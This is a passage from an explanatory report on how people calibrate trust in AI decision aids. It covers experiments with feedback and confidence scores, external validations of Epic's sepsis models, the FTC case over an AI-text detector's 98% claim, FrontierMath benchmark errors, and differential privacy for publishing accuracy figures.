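People with feedback moved their estimates further towards the AI's, both when this made them more accurate and when it made them less accurate. They gained overall because the AI was usually more accurate than they were. But the share of estimates that improved was the same with and without feedback, so there is little sign that people learned when to follow the AI. Ten scored couples may be too few to learn this, and the pattern in an AI's errors on speed dates may be hard for anyone to see.

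Feedback also made people react to single errors. When following the AI had made an estimate worse, people who knew this gave its advice less weight for the next couple, and their next estimate tended to be less accurate. People without feedback did not show the same drop in reliance. This analysis was exploratory. In a clinic, a nurse who learns that the tool's advice sent a seriously ill patient home may overrule it for the rest of the day, though one error is weak evidence about how it will do on the next patient. A monthly total would include the same error without drawing attention to it, so it might give her a steadier view of the tool.

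### Seeing which cases are hard

Users who know only a system's overall accuracy can still rely on it selectively if they can tell which cases are too hard for them. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) gave students a decision aid and told them that it was right 70% of the time. In a task where they judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right, the students on their own were right about 95% of the time on easy images and little more than half of the time on hard ones. Their best strategy was therefore to use the aid only for the hard images.

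Students broadly did this. In the first experiment, 55 of them looked for cancer in mammograms and another 32 judged the dots, with no feedback after the practice stage. They were right on about nine in ten easy images and overruled the aid when its advice was wrong. On the hard images for which the aid gave advice, they were right on about 60%, but could have reached 70% by always following it.

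In the second experiment, students had to press a key and wait one second to see the aid's answer. The 162 students asked for it on about a third of hard images and 8% of easy ones. Practice with hard images, in which students were told whether each answer was correct, raised the request rate on hard images from 30% to 40%. Practice did not improve their performance, so the most likely explanation for the increase is that they had learned how poorly they did the task.

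Some of these students also received a summary after each block of 80 images, showing their own accuracy on easy and hard images separately. The summary had no consistent effect. Among students who had practised only on easy images, those who received it asked for help on 15% of images, compared with 24% for those who did not. Liang and colleagues suspect that the summary encouraged some students to try to improve their own scores, although it was meant to show them that the aid was better.

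In the third experiment, the summary also included the aid's accuracy, which was about 70% on both kinds of image. Half of the 65 students also read that they could beat everyone in the previous experiment by using the aid for the hard images, and after each block they saw how much better they would have done that way. These students asked for help on 56% of the hard images, while students without the hint asked on 47%, a difference that was not significant. The students with the hint were right on 65% of the hard images, but would have been right on about 70% if they had asked for help every time.

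Knowing the aid's accuracy, their own accuracy and the best strategy was therefore not enough to make people follow that strategy. Some may have wanted to master the task, a reasonable aim for a student and possibly for a nurse in training. Requests on hard images rose during the experiment, so more time might have closed some of the gap.

Students also requested advice on some easy images, where they hardly needed it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the students were checking the aid against answers they already knew. This is a sensible way to judge an aid without outside feedback, and a nurse could do the same with patients whose condition is obvious. However, it worked in the experiment because the aid was equally accurate on easy and hard images, and the students knew this. A vendor's overall accuracy figure doesn't guarantee that a system is as accurate on hard cases as on easy ones.

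### The comparison nobody made

None of these experiments shows how much worse off users are with only an overall score than with right-or-wrong feedback on every case. Jones and colleagues and Ahn and colleagues compared giving this feedback with giving no performance information. Liang and colleagues varied the summaries that students saw between blocks, but all the students had been told during practice whether their own answers were right.

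A direct test would give two groups the same cases and the same advice from a system that is right about most cases but fails on one recognisable kind. One group would learn after each case whether the system was right, and the other would learn only how many cases it got right at the end of each block. Both groups would have to learn their own scores in the same form, since people use these when deciding whether to defer. Researchers could then use a later set of cases to see whether case-by-case feedback makes people more selective about when they follow the system or only changes how often they follow it. If it doesn't make them more selective, a clinic that can release only a total loses little by not giving feedback on each case.

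### Confidence and accuracy on similar cases

A system can also tell users something about the case in front of them without revealing its outcome. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared two ways of doing this against simply stating the AI's overall accuracy. Their 272 participants used census data to judge whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. After 10 practice cases, participants judged 40 for a bonus, and the AI predicted 32 of these correctly.

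One group of participants saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. Another saw its accuracy "for similar individuals" beside its overall accuracy of 80%. To calculate the accuracy for similar individuals, the researchers trained a simpler model, a decision tree, on the AI's record of right and wrong predictions. The tree sorts people into small groups by a series of questions about things like age and education. Participants saw the share of the person's group for whom the AI had been right. This resembles the separate figures for adults and children in the triage example, except that a program chose the groups.

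| What participants saw | Average score | Correct out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.780 | 31.2 |
| Predictions | 0.790 | 31.6 |
| Predictions and "80% accurate" | 0.796 | 31.8 |
| Predictions and confidence | 0.825 | 33.0 |
| Predictions, "80% accurate" and accuracy on similar cases | 0.815 | 32.6 |

Only the last two groups scored significantly higher than people without an AI. The group that read the overall figure did not, so the data don't fully support Behzad and colleagues' claim that any level of information about the AI's performance improved people's scores.

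The comparison with people who had no AI also combines the effect of the predictions with the effect of the information about them. Compared with people who saw only the predictions, those also shown confidence got 1.4 more answers right out of 40, and those also shown accuracy on similar cases got 1 more. The paper doesn't test these differences. Judging by its standard errors, the first is borderline significant and the second could well be due to chance. The researchers also recruited the group without an AI separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to it.

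Even so, only the last two groups got more than the 32 correct answers they could have had by copying the AI. To do that, people must overrule the AI in some of the cases where it is wrong.

### When the number beside the prediction misleads

The researchers chose the AI's errors so that half came with confidence and similar-case figures below 80%, which correctly suggested that the AI might be wrong, and half came with figures above 80%, which wrongly suggested that it was right. The next table gives the odds that people followed the AI, relative to the odds for people who saw only its predictions. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

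| The AI's prediction | "80% accurate" | Confidence | Accuracy on similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Wrong, with a low figure | 1.4 (uncertain) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong, with a high figure | 1.3 (uncertain) | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The overall figure raised reliance by about the same amount across cases, though the increase for wrong predictions could be due to chance. High figures for single cases raised reliance, and low ones reduced it. In trust calibration terms, the overall figure changed the level of people's trust, while the case figures improved its resolution.

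The figures helped only as far as they were reliable. Over all the AI's errors, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and neither group followed wrong predictions significantly less often than people who saw no figures. Both groups scored higher mainly because they followed more of the right predictions. Accuracy on similar cases seems to have misled people a little less than confidence did, but the difference was not significant. The decision tree behind the similar-case figure correctly judged whether the AI had made a mistake only 66% of the time, so a better one might have helped more.

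Rechkemmer and Yin probably found no such effect on behaviour because each participant saw only high scores or only low ones, so the scores couldn't help them choose between cases.

Every participant in the income task learned after each decision whether it was correct. Because there were only two possible answers, they also learned whether the AI had been right. The group that read "80% accurate" therefore had more than that figure to judge the AI by, since its members had seen ten results before the paid cases began. People who saw only predictions could have worked out the AI's accuracy from the same feedback, which may be why stating it added so little.

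*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) compared an overall figure with updates on single cases more directly. In the experiment, 30 flight instructors used a program that helps pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Half knew only the program's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence. In a flight simulator, the second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Here too people had some feedback, since a pilot can feel whether the aircraft is recovering, but a nurse who sends a patient home usually gets no such signal.

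### Confidence scores that are wrong on average

Without feedback, users cannot check whether an AI's confidence scores can be trusted. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with an AI's answer and confidence score. People working alone correctly identified about 65% of such photographs. The AI's accuracy was about 70% in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in the first, 70% in the second and 80% in the third.

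After ten practice photographs without feedback, most people thought the AI's confidence was about right. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed that its confidence did not match its accuracy. The participants then judged 30 more photographs, again without feedback.

A second experiment, with another 126 people, added what Li and colleagues call "trust calibration support" to the practice stage. Participants read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also learned after each photograph whether their final answer was correct, and at the end they saw the AI's overall accuracy and their own.

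| The AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, without support | Advice adopted, with support | Gain in accuracy, without support | Gain in accuracy, with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without support, people followed the AI more when its confidence scores were higher, although its answers were no better. People who had no other figure seem to have taken the average score as the AI's overall accuracy. Those with an overconfident AI adopted more of its wrong answers, and those with an underconfident AI rejected more of its right ones. Both mistakes lowered their potential accuracy gain by about 5 points.

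With support, about three-quarters of people recognised that the confidence scores were too high or too low, but their final answers did not improve. Users of the overconfident AI became too sceptical and adopted less of both its good and its bad advice. They also lost trust in its predictions, although their accuracy had not changed. Users of the underconfident AI learned that it was more accurate than its scores indicated, but they followed its advice hardly any more than before.

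The wording of the warning may have caused some of this over-correction. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence but achieves 70% accuracy, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. People could have judged how far to adjust from a statement such as "this AI's scores are about 10 points too high."

Support combined a warning, verdicts on ten photographs and both overall scores, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The results for people with the well-calibrated AI provide a hint, because for them the warning contained no bad news. They still received the verdicts and scores, but neither their reliance nor their accuracy changed detectably. Ten cases may have been too few, or the AI's ability may have been too close to their own for the feedback to matter.

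If a vendor's tool displays confidence scores, the most useful thing to report alongside overall accuracy is probably evidence that the scores match that accuracy. A clinic can roughly check this without knowing any patient's outcome. If the vendor reports 80% accuracy but the tool's average confidence on the clinic's patients is 95%, either the scores are too high or the clinic's patients are much easier cases than those in the test.

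### Telling users where a system fails

When users see only a number beside each prediction, they have to guess why a case is risky. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested written descriptions of how an AI performs on particular types of cases. Their 225 participants looked for fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate, both by helping them spot the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was strong.

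For the triage tool, a description might read "often wrong about young children with a fever". A nurse can remember that and apply it quickly, and it discloses nothing about any one child. But somebody with access to the outcomes has to discover the weakness first. A description can also cover only the failures that its author has found, so a nurse may wrongly assume that the tool is reliable for patients the description doesn't mention.

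In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested a debugging exercise that they hoped would help people judge an AI's advice by having them examine its performance closely. Their 234 participants relied on the AI less, perhaps because the exercise showed them its weaknesses so early, but their reliance did not become more appropriate.

Asking users to correct a system can have a similar effect. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust and Impressions of Model Accuracy* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan had people review the output of a program that detects objects in images. People who had to correct the program trusted it less and thought it less accurate than those who did not, even when it improved in response.

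Many organisations collect corrections because they are a cheap source of ground truth. A clinic that asks its nurses to report every mistake by the triage tool would learn which cases the tool got wrong, but the nurses might come to think the tool is worse than it is. The clinic could also show them how many patients the tool triaged correctly alongside the number of reports, although the experiment did not test whether that helps.

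## What records and surveys of systems in use show

An experimenter knows the right answer to every case and decides what to tell people, but a hospital that buys a prediction tool starts with the vendor's accuracy figure. It may learn that the figure doesn't hold for its patients only if somebody compares thousands of the tool's predictions with what happened afterwards. The best-documented example concerns sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill.

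### The first Epic sepsis model

In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic Systems' health-record software. In 2018, Epic released a model that gave each patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet, a measure of how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from those without it.

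Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. They also counted what would happen if the hospital sent an alert at a score of 6 or more, and the following table is based on those counts.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
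|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Yet its overall accuracy was about 80%, the same as the triage tool's in the earlier examples. A model that never sent an alert would have been correct for about 93% of these stays.

Even the 843 correct alerts overstate the benefit, because all but 183 of those patients got antibiotics in time anyway. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one who had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time.

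Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The disagreement was largely about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US public-health authorities and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. The fall to 0.63 therefore reflects both different patients and a different method of evaluation, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

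A later evaluation at the same hospital shows more clearly how timing affects measured accuracy. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an analysis of 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. Based on scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when the analysis used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely better than chance, with only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for suspected infection. A vendor could have reported any of these three figures as the model's performance.

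The researchers suspected that the model's predictions partly reflected doctors' own suspicions, through the tests and treatments they ordered. If so, its alerts would often have agreed with what a doctor already thought. In Lu and Yin's experiments, people who had no other information trusted a model more when it agreed with them. Doctors could have come to trust the sepsis model for the same reason, which has little to do with its usefulness, but nobody tested whether they did.

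Results elsewhere varied widely. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations. Researchers at Northwell Health reviewed and pooled outside evaluations of several Epic tools and found an AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to TechTarget.

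Customers were unlikely to discover this from the vendor's documents. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) quotes the Michigan researchers' complaint that the spread of proprietary models had led to confidential performance documents that were not peer reviewed. The evidence came from researchers inside hospitals, who could see both the scores and the patients' records.

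These studies measured the model, not anyone's trust in it. The number of hospitals that adopted it reflects decisions by managers, who may have chosen it because it came with software they already had. Nurses who received its alerts may have had no say in those decisions and may have learned to ignore the alerts.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems.

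This time the developer's figure held up fairly well. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the study found 0.82 to 0.92. The new version also performed better than the old one at all four sites. However, the paper's source for Epic's figure is a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company, a source other customers can't look up.

The next table shows the results for each system when the alert threshold is low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

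| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three hospitals. A doctor who moved from one of these hospitals to another would have to relearn what a score means.

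MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than a flagged patient in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Staff who care most about whether an alert is worth answering would expect too much of MetroHealth's alerts if they relied on AUROC alone.

The last row matters for interpreting the model's results. Epic advises against using a score from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the share that the model caught there from 60% to about 42%. The exclusion is reasonable in a test of the model's predictions, but the hospital still has to treat these patients, and a nurse who read only the 60% figure would expect the model to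 catch more cases than it does.

At the same thresholds, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts to reduce this number, but that doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The study also checked performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those linked to how common sepsis was in each group. Each health system analysed its own records and shared only the results, so hospitals can run such a check without exchanging patient data.

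The study could have overstated the model's performance because it counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt them to do so. The rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect unlikely. But the alerts were live throughout, so the sepsis labels used to test the model were never fully independent of it.

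### Public summaries of cleared medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for medical devices it clears. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries for 691 AI devices. Only 24% reported sensitivity, the share of true cases that the device detected, and 22% reported specificity, the share of other patients it correctly identified as not having the condition. About 95% lacked demographic information about the people in the tests.

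*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 devices. Summaries for 505 of them (56%) reported a clinical performance study. Of those 505, 29% gave data by sex and 23% addressed age groups, which is 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. A clinic would therefore usually find no data for comparing a tool's accuracy in adults and children.

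The two reviews counted different things, and neither shows how much testing took place. FDA reviewers see material that the summaries omit, and a vendor may show a hospital more under contract. Some devices also measure or process images, and "right" and "wrong" describe that work poorly.

A user with no other source, though, is no better off than if nobody had done the test. A doctor at a small practice can't assume that the missing results were good. These reviews examined only documents, so they don't show whether doctors trust devices with fuller summaries more, and few doctors may ever open a summary.

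### An AI-text detector advertised at 98%

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case in which the developer's test results had been public all along. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that marks sentences as likely to come from a person or from an AI system. The FTC's *Complaint* records that between November 2022 and June 2024 the company's website variously claimed "98%" and "98.3%" accuracy. The website named ChatGPT, Claude and other systems, and said the tool had learned from blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. For part of that time, customers could pay $49 a month for unlimited use.

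Students in Norway had built the model behind Workado's tool for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online for anyone to use. They trained it on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from the students' tests on academic text of this kind. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing, and the company had not tested the tool on that.

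The students published the model's results on a mixture of human and AI writing from outside academia. Its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The fair comparison for overall accuracy is 98.3% with 74.5%. Public accounts of the case often compare the 98% with the 53% instead, although these measure different things. The FTC itself called 53% the "accuracy rate" when it announced the settlement.

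The difference affects what a user should do with the tool. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have been right about roughly 96% of the human texts, since the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. It would have missed almost half of the AI texts but wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones. A coin toss would have wrongly flagged half of the human texts, so an official's description of the model as "no better than a coin toss" would be unfair. Users would have had reason to give some weight to its flags but very little to its all-clears, while a teacher who knew only the 98% figure would have trusted both.

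Some customers could have caught errors themselves. A person who pastes in her own writing knows the tool is wrong if it flags that writing. But according to the website, the tool was so good that it would flag human writing if it "sounds robotic". A customer who believed this would take an error as advice on her style. A teacher checking a student's essay would not have had this first-hand knowledge of who wrote it.

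The settlement requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, and to keep that evidence, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). The proposed terms also required the company to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none.

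Workado, which did not formally admit wrongdoing, also had to email its customers about the settlement. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* quotes the draft message, in which the company says it has stopped making the 98% claim and will not make such claims without proof. The quoted passage gives no corrected figure, so customers would have learned that the 98% figure was unsupported but not how accurate the detector was.

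The same article quotes an FTC official as saying that consumers "trusted" the detector. The official inferred this from people's use of it. The complaint contains no survey of customers and no record of what they did after the detector flagged a text. Some may have paid for the tool and still checked its results against another detector's.

### A sealed mathematics test with errors in it

Workado's critics could compare its advertisement with a public test, but readers of scores on a private benchmark have no such document to check. The benchmark itself may also contain mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Epoch keeps nearly all of the problems private. Until June 2026, the public could see 12 of the 350.

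In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded faults in two problems from Tier 4, the hardest group. The grading program for one problem was faulty, and five versions of OpenAI's models had actually solved it. The other problem had an error in the question itself. Epoch also found an error in one of the public problems, where several models had been correctly answering the question as printed.

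A much larger review followed, with AI systems helping to look for mistakes. On 11 May, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that it had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, it announced in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. If every fault had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. The actual effect depends on the faults, since a model can also match a wrong answer key or solve a badly worded question as its author intended. The consultancy Digital Applied reports in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% on the old Tier 4 to 72.5% on the new one. The figures come from different sources and dates, so they are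 a rough guide at best.

Nobody could have detected this from the scores, because a model loses a point whether it fails a sound problem or solves a faulty one. The margins of error printed beside the results didn't reveal it either. Epoch gave Gemini 3 Pro's score on Tier 4 as 19%, plus or minus 6 points, but such a margin accounts for chance variation in a small sample of problems, not for mistakes in the answers.

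Some scores also include technical failures. In that test of Gemini 3 Pro, 3 of the 48 private problems counted as wrong because the connection to the model kept failing. An earlier test of Grok 4 had such errors on 8 of 48. Epoch disclosed both, but a reader who saw only the percentage in a news story would have taken every lost point as a failure at mathematics.

OpenAI, whose models Epoch scores, funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. It could therefore inspect questions that its competitors and the public could not, but that doesn't show that it noticed the errors earlier or gained from them.

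Epoch deserves credit for the correction, which no outsider was in a position to make because Epoch held the answers. No one has measured how much people trusted the old scores or whether anyone chose a model because of them. The scores may still have been useful for ranking models if the faults affected all models alike, but anyone who read a score of 35% as the share of such problems the model could solve may have been badly misled.

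### Error rates from private conversations

Benchmark questions may be unlike what users ask, so some developers also test their models on real conversations. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's document on the model's testing and risks, describes one such test. OpenAI gave the model prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and had another AI model with web access check the factual claims in the answers.

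With web search, 4.8% of answers from GPT-5's reasoning version contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22% for o3, an earlier reasoning model. The rate was 11.6% for GPT-5's faster version, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o. OpenAI published these rates but not the conversations behind them, which users whose messages might be included would want kept private.

Each rate still combines all subjects, so a user who asks mainly about drug doses or tax law can't tell whether her questions are safer or riskier than average. OpenAI could have reported rates by subject without releasing any messages, as long as each subject had enough conversations.

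The grading behind these error rates is also less precise than it looks. When people checked claims that the grading model had assessed, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. Even so, the grader marked only 4.5% of the reasoning version's individual claims as wrong, so if the checked claims were typical, people disagreed with the grader more than five times as often as it found an error. The comparison between old and new models is probably more reliable than either rate alone, because the same grader judged both.

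A user can't compare these rates with her own experience unless she checks the answers she gets. The system card did not report whether people who read it relied on the model differently, and the great majority of ChatGPT's users have surely never opened it.

### How many hospitals check for themselves

The sepsis evaluations required staff who could match scores to outcomes, and not every hospital has such staff. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports how common such checks are, based on a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their health record system. Among hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

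Hospitals were more likely to run local tests if they had higher profit margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models. This is worrying because small independent hospitals may treat patients unlike those in the vendor's test data, and so may have the most to learn from local tests.

A later government report, ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these hospitals, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Local testing has probably become more common, but the two reports may count evaluations differently, which could explain part of the rise from 61% to 82%.

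Both rely on hospitals' own reports. A hospital could answer yes whether it checked one model once, before switching it on, or reviews every model each month. The answers also don't show whether the test went well, or whether the nurses who use the model learned the result. A hospital can know a tool's local accuracy for children and still give its staff only the vendor's overall figure.

### What clinicians say they want to know

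Interviews give a better idea of what staff would do with more information. In *"Hello AI"* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they tried an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer from tissue images. They asked what the pathologists would need to know when first introduced to such a system.

The pathologists wanted to know the AI system's strengths and weaknesses, including which kinds of tissue it found difficult. They also asked about its "point of view". Pathologists grading the same cancer can disagree in good faith, with some inclined to call a borderline case more serious, and a user who knows a system's tendency can allow for it. Some wanted to know what its designers had aimed for, such as catching every possible cancer or avoiding false alarms. They compared this information to what they learn over time about the colleagues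 they ask for second opinions.

Pathologists can't answer any of these questions from an overall accuracy figure. A system that overcalls doubtful cases can be as accurate as one that misses them, but a pathologist would want to check different outputs from each. Most of the information the pathologists asked for describes the system in general, so a developer could supply it without identifying a patient.

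But people may not always use the information they ask for. When ONC dropped its source-attribute rule, it cited reports of low engagement. The pathologists were talking to researchers about a system that was new to them, and they had time set aside to think about it. Cai and colleagues were interested in that first introduction. A short briefing before people start using a tool may reach more of them than a link on the screen.

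21 interviews are too few to establish how common these wishes are among doctors. The findings also may not apply to a nurse in an emergency department, who has less time than a pathologist examining an image. The study also didn't test whether people who received such a briefing made better decisions about when to follow the system.

### Separating the figure from everything else

These records can't establish that a misleading figure caused misplaced trust, because they don't show what the same users would have done with a better figure. Hospitals with Epic's model differed from others in their software, patients and budgets. Workado's customers had sought out a detector before they read that Workado's was 98% accurate, so they may already have been inclined to trust it.

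Even a complete log of responses would be hard to interpret. If doctors ignored most sepsis alerts after the 2021 study appeared, the reason might be that they had read it, that they were tired of false alarms, or that the hospital was short of staff. A doctor who followed an alert might have been about to order the same test anyway.

Published cases are also not a representative sample. Someone has to suspect a problem, obtain the outcomes and think the result worth publishing, and people have less reason to do this when a tool works as advertised. The cases show that a stated figure can be badly wrong for the people using the tool, but not how often this happens.

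The switch from one version of the sepsis model to the next at the four health systems was close to a natural experiment, because the alerts came from a new version while the rest of the workflow stayed the same. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. A record of how often staff acted on alerts before and after the switch would have shown whether they relied on the alerts more when the alerts were more accurate. A hospital could also test the effect of stating an accuracy figure by telling staff on randomly chosen wards how accurate the new version was on the hospital's own patients, while staff on the other wards received the same alerts without the figure.

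## Ways to say more about reliability without exposing records

A clinic that publishes only a tool's overall accuracy on its patients can still reveal one patient's outcome. Suppose the clinic reports that its triage tool was right for 80 of 100 patients. One patient then asks for her record to be deleted, and the clinic publishes a new figure for the other 99. A figure of 79.8% (79 of 99) means the tool was right about her, and 80.8% (80 of 99) means it was wrong. Anyone who also knows the tool's output for her can then work out whether she needed a doctor.

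The same subtraction works on any two groups that differ by one person, such as "all patients" and "all patients under 90" at a clinic with only one patient aged 90 or older.

More detailed statistics can reveal more about the records behind them. A ROC curve plots the share of true cases a tool catches against the share of non-cases it wrongly flags, at every alert threshold. *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning* (2014) warns that someone with prior knowledge of a private test set may be able to reconstruct it from the exact curve. *DPAUC* (2022) describes a simple way to find an unknown outcome by trying each possible answer to see which one reproduces the published curve.

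Hiding small groups doesn't help if readers can work out what is missing. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives an example from the company's chatbot data. If 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, the hidden high-frustration category must contain one conversation. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it exposes something about an identifiable person or organisation. That is reasonable for anonymous chats, but a clinic's patients may be identifiable to neighbours and colleagues who know when they came in.

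### Adding noise to a total

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published figure, whatever they know already. The publisher adds random noise to the figure, and a number called ε (epsilon) controls how much. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of results E,

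Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

One person's record can't make any result much more likely. The δ is a small allowance for exceptions, and the method below doesn't need it.

To publish the triage tool's accuracy for a group whose size is public, the clinic adds noise to the number of correct outputs and divides by the group's size. If each patient contributes one case, changing whether one patient's output counts as correct changes the count by 1. The clinic can use Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, whose probability density falls by a factor of e^ε with each step of 1 away from zero. A change of 1 in the true count therefore can't make any published result more than e^ε times as likely.

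At ε = 0.5, that factor is about 1.65. Suppose a colleague knows the verdicts on 99 of the 100 patients and thinks there is an 80% chance that the tool was right about the last one. She could work out the answer from the exact total, but after seeing the noisy total she should still put the chance between 71% and 87%.

The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 2.8 cases. The next table converts this into percentage points and compares it with ordinary sampling error for a tool that is 80% accurate.

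| Cases in the group | Standard deviation of the noise | Sampling error | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 points | 12.6 points | 31 points |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 5.7 points | 8 points |
| 200 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3 points | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |

At 50 cases, the noise equals the sampling error. With more cases it soon matters little, because it is inversely proportional to the number of cases, while sampling error is inversely proportional only to the square root of that number. In a figure for 1,000 patients, the noise adds very little to the total error.

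Adding noise can also let a clinic publish group figures that a small-count rule would hide. In the earlier example, the tool was right for 72 of 80 adults and 8 of 20 children, but under the small-count rule the clinic could publish only the overall 80%. With noise at ε = 0.5, it could publish both group figures, with standard deviations of about 3.5 points for adults and 14 points for children. Since the true gap is 50 points, readers would nearly always see that the tool does worse with children. A clinic that must follow the CMS rule would still have to ask whether the agency accepts noisy counts.

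### Why repeated releases cost more

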